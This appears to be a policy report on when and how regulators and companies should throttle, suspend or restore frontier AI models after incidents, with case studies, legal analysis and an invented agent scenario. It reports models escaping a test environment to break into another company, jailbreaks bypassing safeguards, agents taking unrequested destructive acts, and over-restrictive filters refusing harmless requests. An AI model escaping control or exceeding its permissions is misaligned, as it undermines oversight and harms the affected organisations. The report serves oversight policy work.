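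Anthropic might have avoided the order by restricting the model voluntarily. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that this "would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had first asked for a shutdown without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Cruise faced a similar choice in August 2023 and agreed to halve its fleet.

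However, halving the use of Fable 5 would have done little about the danger officials described, because a usage cap barely slows a determined attacker such as a foreign intelligence service. Limiting access to approved users, or changing what the model would do, would have addressed the concern more directly, and Anthropic and the government eventually did both.

### The return, with a stricter filter

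Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, came back first. According to Semafor, Lutnick wrote on 26 June that there were enough safeguards to let "certain trusted partners" use it, but his letter did not mention Fable 5. This order follows from the choice of an allowlist, because the government knew which organisations would be using Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

Two other companies restricted new models at release that year, as a precaution rather than in response to an incident with the model. On the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, O'Brien reported. OpenAI said the model was below its own risk threshold but might have unforeseen risks, and it planned a wider release within weeks. On 30 September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for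 the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Neither company took a working service away from the public, so we can learn little from either case about the harm a cut would do.

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests and answers. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Users had complained before the shutdown that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

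A filter can block many harmless requests and still block far fewer than a cap would for each harmful request stopped. Suppose one request in 100,000 is part of an attack, and a filter catches nearly all of those but also wrongly blocks one harmless request in 100. The filter blocks about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, while a cap that turns away requests at random blocks about 100,000. But the filter helps only against misuse that it recognises. Anthropic's 99 per cent figure covers a single technique, and an attacker who finds a new one may get past the filter.

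Anthropic passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so honest users still get an answer. But Anthropic also said Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could match Fable 5's results in the Amazon report. If so, the filter partly just changes which Anthropic model answers the request, unless Opus 4.8 refuses. Sending those requests to a weaker model does remove the extra danger if officials were right that Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous.

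Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and faster reports of serious safeguard failures, and began working with other companies on a common scale for rating such failures. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce. Officials may have valued these promises as much as the filter, so we cannot tell whether the filter alone would have been enough.

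*Fable’s Return and Fallout* reported that some users complained within days that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with less intrusive safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and that medical and biology questions would trigger 85 per cent fewer interventions.

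These figures measure how the change affected customers. As with Meta's release checks, a filter that intervenes less often may be more accurate or merely more lenient. To find out which, Anthropic would need to run the old and new filters on the same set of known attacks and harmless requests.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic also limited how much subscribers could use it, but gave no safety reason for doing so. Until 7 July, subscribers on most paid plans could use the model for up to half of their weekly allowance, and after that they would have to buy credits. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic later extended subscribers' access to 12 July. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on the commercial effects of the shutdown, lists the allowance and the filter together as conditions of the model's return. An observer who treated both as responses to the Amazon finding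 would overestimate how far Anthropic had throttled the model in response to it.

### Where the users went

*Quantitative Analysis* examined whether the shutdown drove customers to competitors. It counted the tokens developers sent to each company every week through OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6 per cent in the last full week of the shutdown. Over the same period, the share of GLM-5.2, a new model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7 per cent. The article concluded that GLM had taken most of what Anthropic lost.

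Anthropic's traffic fell only about 5 per cent, from 5.95 trillion tokens a week to 5.63 trillion, because total traffic on the platform was growing. That was still above the roughly 4.6 trillion it had before Fable 5 existed, so many developers probably went back to Anthropic's older models or never left them. The article's daily figures show that an earlier version of GLM, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day, close to 2 per cent of the total. The weekly shares apparently leave this out.

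Z.ai also announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the shutdown, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. A cheap and capable new model would have gained users even without the shutdown. Chinese models already held the top four places on OpenRouter the week before, according to Fortune (2026). OpenRouter could better estimate the shutdown's effect by tracking the accounts that used Fable 5 during its three days and comparing them with similar accounts that never tried it.

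Even a precise count of the customers who left would not measure harm, which depends on what they did with the substitute. GLM-5.2 is a worrying substitute, at least for control, because it is an open model that no operator can throttle.

The shutdown also took a tool away from people trying to prevent attacks. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June, and many were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told the publication that blunt restrictions could slow repairs and push people towards less transparent workarounds. If a session helps a company fix a flaw before an attacker finds it, losing that session increases expected harm, even if the company doesn't switch to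 anything else. A count of the attacks the shutdown prevented would have to subtract the attacks those repairs would have stopped.

Overly strict filters can have a similar effect. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five US senators described a company that OpenAI models broke into in July after escaping from an internal test. The company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models' refusals hindered its work. This is a single example, and the senators did not name the American models the company tried. They worried that sudden, unexplained restrictions would push more customers towards Chinese models, and gave the administration 30 days to set out its criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting such restrictions.

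## Laws and company policies: who may order a cut and on what grounds

An AI company can cut the use of its own model at any time, subject to its contracts. A government needs legal authority to force a cut. The scope of that authority depends on who can issue the order, what has to happen first, how strong the evidence must be, whether the order can be partial and how it ends.

### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

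The European Union's AI Act explicitly empowers the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to restrict a general-purpose model already in use. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office could enforce the Act's rules for such models from 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August.

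*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer, "where necessary and appropriate", to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Throttling would come under "restrict". The article doesn't mention caps on users or requests, but its wording seems broad enough to include them.

The power covers only the EU market. If a fifth of a model's use is in the EU, halving use there reduces worldwide use by a tenth and doesn't affect attackers elsewhere.

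Article 93 lets the Commission ask for mitigation, such as a better filter, only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which roughly means a large-scale danger from the most capable models. That test doesn't apply to restricting or recalling a model. Read literally, the article requires more evidence to request a filter than to request a recall, which is odd because a filter is the milder response. The Commission would still have to show that a recall was necessary and appropriate, and a court might well expect strong evidence for that.

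Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model. It can then ask for access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it. Neither article sets a deadline for finishing the evaluation. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so it might struggle to complete a thorough evaluation in the first days after an incident.

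A request from the Commission is effectively mandatory. A developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, 3 per cent is €600 million.

Article 93 sets no end date for a restriction and doesn't require the Commission to review it. It also lets a developer offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make those commitments binding and close the case. A developer could offer a usage cap, much as Cruise agreed to halve its fleet, but the Commission could enforce the cap.

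On 11 September 2026, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Reserving all three measures for extreme cases makes more sense for a recall than for a mild, temporary cap, which is most useful as a precaution while the evidence is still weak.

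### Models that escape from a test

The spokesman was answering a question about AI agents that had attacked other organisations. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

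The Act gives some support to both sides. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. But Article 55 itself requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use.

Even if the Act applies, restricting market availability has no effect on a model that isn't on the market. To limit how many copies a company runs in its own laboratory, the Commission would probably have to request a mitigation measure, which it can do only after an evaluation.

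### Chatbots and other products

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The law makes the AI Office solely responsible for most products whose developer also built the underlying model (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This would normally include a chatbot run by the company that trained its model.

The procedure for these products is much more detailed than the one in Article 93. The AI Office can open an investigation once it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the Act. Before ruling against a company, it must share its preliminary findings and explain which measures it is considering. The company can see the evidence on confidential terms and challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. The AI Office must publish the decision.

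The Omnibus also lets the AI Office reopen a case that it closed in return for commitments if the facts have changed materially, if the company has broken its commitments, or if the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. If California's vehicle regulator had restored Cruise's fleet before learning about the dragging, it could have used a ground like the last one against the company.

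However, this procedure starts with a breach of the rules, and a model can become dangerous without one. Companies also can't comply with some rules just by reducing volume. For example, since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the developer has adequate safeguards.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Regulators can respond only to incidents they know about, so Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the Act, adds fixed deadlines. Two American states have set their own deadlines, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang,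 Kodama et al., 2026) compares with the European ones.

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
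| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Under the Code, the reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, which could be months after a death. The first report has to describe the harm, what the company has done or plans to do about it, and what it recommends that the authorities do, but the root cause analysis can follow later. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A regulator may therefore have to decide on a restriction before anyone knows the cause, and throttling is best suited to that situation.

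California and New York can learn of an incident quickly under these laws but can do little about it. Zhang and colleagues describe both laws as requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report incidents, but mention no power to order a cut. The maximum penalty is $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York, far less than the EU's 3 per cent of turnover.

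One European reporting rule gives companies a reason to prefer throttling to an immediate patch. If investigating a serious incident would involve altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause, the developer must tell the authorities first. The law firm Freshfields says such alterations could include replacing or reconfiguring the components involved. A usage cap reduces exposure while leaving the faulty system intact for investigators. The rule applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and the Omnibus postponed the main obligations for those systems to December 2027 or August 2028.

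### The American export-control letter

The US government had no comparable AI law when it acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, so it used export controls. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was an "is-informed letter", which tells an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports. In this case, Anthropic needed a licence for any access by a foreign national. The law firm called this use of export controls unprecedented.

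The commerce secretary signed the export control letter to Anthropic ten days after a 2 June executive order on reviewing new models before release. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) links the two. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic said it received no specific details of the security concern, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Outsiders therefore had no stated test for judging the letter, and Anthropic had few specifics to dispute.

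Export controls can produce a partial cut, but they select users by nationality rather than by risk or amount of use. The June order could have let an American criminal keep access while cutting off a French hospital. It led to a full withdrawal only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers to consider whether they need a way to check nationality. If they build one, a similar order might leave most American users with access.

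Licences are better suited to restoring access in steps. The Commerce Department could license trusted partners before it lifted the order for everyone else, and in principle it could cap usage under those licences.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not yet passed a law to replace this improvised power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals pending in early December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

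- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The power to block a model might include the power to cap its use, but Congress would do better to state this explicitly. In 2023, California's vehicle regulator had no power to cap the size of Cruise's fleet, so it could only ask the company to reduce it.

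Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which leaked in October. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That standard would exclude most of the incidents discussed so far, and might exclude even a chatbot that contributed to several suicides.

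It could also be a poor test for real catastrophes. If the court required proof that the danger was more likely than not, it would let through a model with a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The rule in the statistics section would block that model if leaving a dangerous model alone is much worse than restricting a safe one.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that several of the companies signed on 29 September 2026, doesn't fill the gap. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor could check whether a company follows its plan for restricting a model, but only if the company has one.

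### China's emergency plans

China treats AI incidents as part of emergency management. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area that needs monitoring. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines cover preparation, early warning, response and recovery, and say that companies should act swiftly once they identify an emergency.

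Zhang and colleagues want China to go further and require developers to commit in advance to specific measures. For the response phase, they suggest suspending or restricting both public and internal access to critically dangerous models. Restricting internal access would cover the escaped-model cases that are causing problems in Europe. They don't say what evidence should trigger a suspension or restriction, or what should end it.

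Chinese regulators have already restricted one AI system for some users but not others. In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. In response, central regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. A national cybersecurity body warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data.

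This is a partial cut to an open system, which its developer could not have throttled. The regulators imposed it, at least formally, because they have authority over the organisations using the agent. Zhang and colleagues don't report how far use fell or whether fewer people lost data.

### What companies have promised

Many AI companies publish policies on severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies. It was published by METR, a research organisation that helped develop the idea of such policies. The table gives the key wording from six policies as they stood in December 2025.

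| Company | What triggers a response | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model reaches a capability threshold | "upgrade our protections" |
| OpenAI | The model reaches a "High" capability threshold | "do not deploy" until the risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
| Google DeepMind | The model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" | Without mitigation, it "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" |
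| Microsoft | A rating of the model's capability, from low to critical | "decisions about appropriate mitigations and deployment" |
| Meta | The model poses a critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate | "we will stop development" |
| xAI | Quantitative thresholds | Procedures that xAI "may utilize" |

These triggers mostly concern a model's capabilities, which a company usually learns from tests before release. A rise in incidents would not set them off if the model's capabilities had stayed the same. METR identifies nine common elements in the policies, and none is a promise to limit the use of a released model after an incident. The nearest is a commitment to halt deployment plans when safeguards aren't ready, which METR found in nine policies, including all six in the table. An individual policy could contain a more specific promise.

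Companies can also withdraw their promises. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause developing a model if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic argued that one company's restraint achieves little if others carry on. METR's policy director worried that without clear thresholds, risk could rise gradually with no single point at which a company had to stop.

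The most explicit commitment to throttling is in the EU's Code of Practice. A company that signs it agrees to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if the model's systemic risks are no longer acceptable or soon won't be. The Code's examples of restriction include "adjusting licenses or usage restrictions". The company must then add safeguards and repeat its risk assessment before it proceeds.

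The weakness is that the company itself defines which risks are acceptable, although it has to justify the definition, use measurable levels for the main risks and allow a safety margin. The Code also suggests limiting access to approved users at first and expanding it as monitoring results come in. This suggestion is for cautious launches, but a company could restore a throttled model in the same way.

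California's SB 53 can make a voluntary promise binding, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework said it would halve use after a certain number of incidents, the company could be fined for breaking that promise. This also gives the company a reason to keep its framework vague.

### Discretion and published tests

Officials can act fastest when the law leaves the decision to them. The June letter had its effect within hours. Under the EU's procedure for requesting mitigation, the AI Office would probably still have been arranging access to the model at that point. Published criteria also cover only dangers that somebody foresaw. A list written in August 2023 would probably not have included a robotaxi pulling over with a pedestrian underneath it.

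Secrecy is easier to justify for AI than for most products, because describing how to get past a model's safeguards helps others do it. That justifies keeping the details from the public, but not from the developer, who needs them to repair the fault. The Omnibus shows that a developer can see the details without their becoming public, because it lets a company see the evidence against it under agreed terms of confidentiality.

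When officials can order a cut without publishing their reasons, companies also cannot prepare to meet standards they haven't seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether an order reflects danger, a political dispute or pressure from a competitor. After the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic would benefit from such a process, and its leaked bill suggests that it wants the government to bear a heavy burden of proof.

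An appeal may also come too late to matter. Under California's vehicle rules, a company may wait 21 days for a hearing on an immediate restriction, which is longer than the order against Anthropic lasted. A partial cut makes such a delay easier to justify, because the company and its customers lose less while they wait if the regulator turns out to be wrong.

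## Triggers, evidence thresholds and reversal criteria for frontier models

The laws and company policies described so far don't specify how many incidents should trigger a cut in a model's use, or how much evidence is needed to reverse it. Researchers and companies have proposed partial answers, mostly about when to act and how to rate a danger, but have written much less about when to restore service.

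### Deciding in advance when to act

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to work out how a model could contribute to a disaster, then choose the signs that should make them act. In their example, a model makes biological weapons easier to design. The company would respond if there was clear evidence that someone had used the model to design a new and dangerous pathogen, or if someone had used it to design something harmless that took similar skills. It would call an emergency meeting, keep the model available only to safety-critical customers, and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem. The switch helps only if the previous model lacks the same skills, which the company would have to test beforehand.

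They also suggest matching the threshold to the response, so that a company can add a filter based on weak evidence but needs much stronger evidence for a shutdown. Throttling would presumably fall in between. The only number they offer is the 3 per cent limit on unsatisfactory answers in one of their invented cases.

Some responses need to be automatic because people would be too slow. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. But an automatic rule covers only dangers that somebody foresaw, so staff also need the authority to act when no threshold has been crossed. An automatic cut can also alert an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that security staff sometimes prefer to watch an intruder first, to identify them and learn how to keep them out.

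They cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any production worker can pull to stop the line, when discussing who should have that authority. An AI company could similarly let any engineer on duty impose a small cut in deployment volume for a few hours, but require a senior manager's approval to extend it.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing before restoring service, ideally with outside auditors, and an extremely high bar for any model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure. They leave the exact requirements to future research. One procedure they describe comes from Covid-19 vaccine trials, which companies paused when a participant fell ill. An independent safety board, not the company, investigated and recommended restarting, staying stopped, or restarting slowly with more tests. Regulators then reviewed its advice. This process caused delays, since AstraZeneca needed approval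 from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

More recent proposals are no more precise. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for written procedures that cover when to revoke access to a model or roll it back, and recommends that companies test them in exercises before adopting them widely. The chipmaker NVIDIA's safety policy comes closer to throttling than most. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), NVIDIA writes that reducing access to a model after detecting misuse can limit further harm. The passage doesn't specify how much misuse would trigger a reduction or how large the reduction would be.

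### Rating a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. During the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had no common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft scale that uses four axes to score jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
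|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could do the same with existing tools | The model works at an expert's level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
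| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

The total score places a jailbreak at one of five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the initial level, for example if the company has no quick way to block the technique, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

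Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner can detect it.

Rating a jailbreak only by the help it adds beyond what attackers can get elsewhere suits decisions about throttling, because restricting a model achieves little if attackers have another source. But a jailbreak's rating can then fall to CJS-0 without anyone fixing it. If ten companies sell models that can all be tricked into the same dangerous task, each can rate its own jailbreak CJS-0 by pointing to the other nine. A regulator would need to rate the danger from all ten together.

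The scale would not have settled the June dispute. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, which implies a capability gain of about zero. Officials believed the jailbreak had unlocked abilities no other model had, which implies a high score. But the scale does show what to test, since both sides could have given weaker models the same tasks and compared the results. Anthropic drafted it after losing access to its own market over this question, although it is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

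The draft includes little about what a company should do at each level. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations once it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, so cutting deployment volume then would come very late. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a similar rating system, modelled on the one security teams use for ordinary software flaws.

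### Small harms and warning signs

Many incidents involve no jailbreak. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding whether an incident of any kind needs an international response and applies them to ten cases. Under these criteria, five cases needed a coordinated response, two needed an alert, and three needed neither.

One of their main recommendations is to act on some events before anyone has been hurt. They would do so when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the dangerous event and its consequences. For example, a developer may see its model help with a weapon but never learn what the user did next. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report smallpox from the first case.

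They also recommend assessing small incidents together if they share a cause. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A regulator that examined one image at a time could have considered each a moderate harm. California's SB 53 sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. European rules for banks use much lower figures, including 100,000 affected clients or €100,000 in losses, and require firms to combine incidents with the same root cause. These thresholds trigger reports, not cuts in use, but a regulator could use the same kinds of measure for both.

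Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that counted as an incident, the trigger would always be met. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance, as banks do for fraud, and acting when the rate exceeds it. If the tolerance were one-fifth above the usual rate, the trigger would be met at about 600,000 people.

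A tolerance can detect a change, but using one means treating the existing level of harm as normal. The 500,000 could include many people whom ChatGPT has made worse and many who would have been just as ill without it. To tell them apart, OpenAI would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT.

The ten test cases are also weak evidence that the criteria work. Most were well-known incidents, so the exercise can't show how many false alarms the criteria would raise in a stream of ordinary reports. Two of the cases that Gomez and colleagues escalated, including the one on psychological harm, scored only 3 out of 5 in each category of harm. The criteria require a 4, so the decision to escalate them seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement.

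### Three views of what to do first

One view is that a company should cut volume while the cause of an incident is unknown. California's vehicle regulator took this approach when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation. O'Brien and colleagues argue that companies will hesitate less over restrictions short of a shutdown because these do less damage, and the same argument applies to cutting volume.

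Anthropic's position in June was closer to a second view, that a company should restrict the specific hazard. It argued that no model can be completely immune to jailbreaks and that most jailbreaks unlock only a narrow behaviour. On this view, a general cut takes a useful tool away from millions of people, including those defending computer systems, because of what a handful might do, while a filter aimed at the narrow behaviour burdens far fewer people.

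A third view is that a company should withdraw a model completely if one more event could be a catastrophe. An unnecessary suspension can be reversed, while a catastrophe such as a pandemic can't. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case of Model D, which hijacks other users' requests, staff shut the model down because of the level of risk, the scale of the problem and the unknown cause. Zhang and colleagues leave more room for a partial cut, since they want companies to commit in advance to either suspending or restricting critically dangerous models.

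These views conflict less than they seem to because they depend on different facts. Cutting volume makes most sense when harm grows with use, the cause is unknown and no safe older version exists. Once engineers can reproduce the fault, or know which feature it affects, a specific restriction is usually better. Such a restriction also works better against a determined attacker, who needs only a few requests to cause harm.

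The case for withdrawal depends on what the remaining use is worth. Suppose a fault creates a 1 per cent chance each week of a disaster that would do €10 billion of damage, an expected loss of €100 million a week. If the service is worth €80 million a week, the company shouldn't keep running it at full volume. Cutting use by nine-tenths reduces the expected loss to €10 million a week if the risk falls in proportion. The company should then keep serving the most valuable tenth of use, such as hospitals, if it is worth €20 million a week, but withdraw the model if it is worth only €5 million. If the danger comes from an attacker who would keep access, the cut leaves the expected loss at €100 million.

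### Criteria for five kinds of incident

The table below combines these proposals with the precedents from earlier sections. Nobody has adopted or tested this combination, and the numbers are starting points for discussion. The evidence thresholds come from the rule in the statistics section, which compares the harm of leaving a dangerous system alone with the harm of limiting a safe one. A threshold of 50 per cent implies that the two mistakes are equally harmful, while a threshold of 1 per cent implies that the first is 99 times as harmful. Each limit ends on its expiry date unless whoever imposed it renews it with fresh evidence.

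| Incident type | Lever | Trigger | Evidence threshold | Reversal criterion | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent minor harm | Rollback, or a usage cap if the old version has the same fault | The rate in the company's logs passes a preset alarm level | 50% chance that the rate has risen | The rate stays normal at each step up | 14 days |
| Misuse by a few users | Blocked accounts and a filter; an allowlist if the users are unknown | Confirmed serious misuse, or a jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above | 20% chance that attackers gain something they can't get elsewhere | Outside testers can't get past the filter, even with variations | 7 days |
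| Harm to dependent users | A time limit that falls gradually from each person's usual use | Signs of crisis stay one-fifth above the usual rate for two weeks | 33% chance that the product is contributing | The rate returns to normal, including among people who left | 90 days |
| Harmful acts by agents | A cap on running copies, tasks or function calls | Serious unauthorised acts pass an alarm level, or a new and worse kind appears | 10% chance of a fault that will recur | Engineers find the cause, the repair passes tests, and few incidents occur at each step up | 30 days |
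| Possible catastrophe | Withdrawal, or an allowlist of vetted users | The model helps with a weapon or escapes control, even if nobody is hurt | 1% chance that the danger is real | Outside evaluators confirm that the danger is gone | 7 days on suspicion; monthly reviews once confirmed |

For frequent minor harm, the precedents are OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o and Microsoft's stepped increases in Bing Chat's caps. Under the table, however, the company would also have to measure error rates at each step.

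The row on misuse follows the Fable 5 case. The expiry is short because testers can quickly try the same tasks on weaker models. If they found no difference within a week, the restriction would end, whereas the June order lasted 18 days.

The table's time limit for dependent users is modeled on Character.AI's shrinking limit, but it starts from each person's usual use, which is gentler on the heaviest users. The evidence threshold is fairly high because wrongly removing a product people depend on can also hurt them.

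The row on agents combines two precedents. Cruise halved its fleet, and Waymo would end its second freeway restriction only after finding and dealing with the root causes.

The closest precedent for responding to a possible catastrophe is the withdrawal and restricted return of the drug natalizumab. The drug's risk turned out to grow with longer treatment, so evaluators would likewise need to test a model on long tasks and over many sessions if people would use it that way.

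Italy provides a precedent for deadlines. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and gave it 20 days to report the steps it had taken in response. As Popchanovska and colleagues describe, OpenAI blocked access in Italy, corrected several of the violations and restored the service that spring, while the authority was still investigating. A regulator can therefore lift a restriction once the main danger has passed, before its investigation ends.

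### An invented incident, from first report to restoration

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that completes 2 million office tasks a day, such as filing documents and paying invoices. About one task in a million, or 14 a week, ends in a serious act that nobody asked for. Then a customer reports that the agent has deleted their backups.

The company saves its logs before changing anything and searches the past seven days. It finds 28 serious acts, spread across 25 customers, so one attacker or one unusual customer can't explain them. An unchanged agent would have a week that bad about once in 1,600 weeks. Even if the company had put the chance that the rate had doubled at only 5 per cent, it should now put it at about 92 per cent, far above the 10 per cent threshold for agents.

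Engineers can't reproduce the deletion. The current version has been running for two months without trouble, so they have no reason to think an older one is safer. So on day 2, the company cuts use to 500,000 tasks a day. Hospitals and other critical customers, which it approved in advance, keep their usual 200,000. Everyone else shares the remaining 300,000, a sixth of their usual total, in proportion to what they used before the incident.

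The company announces that it will review the cap on day 9 and that the cap will expire after 30 days. It also announces that only the approved customers will keep access if the agent commits 14 or more serious acts in the first week. At the doubled rate, the company expects 7 such acts and would see 14 or more only about 1 per cent of the time, so a count that high would suggest that the problem is getting worse. If an agent conceals an act or gets around a control, the company will withdraw it the same day.

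By the review, there have been 6 serious acts in 3.5 million tasks, or 1.7 per million. The earlier rate was 2 per million, and a drop this small could easily be chance, so the cap stays. The company could announce that serious acts fell by 79 per cent, from 28 to 6, but that figure doesn't account for the fall in the number of tasks.

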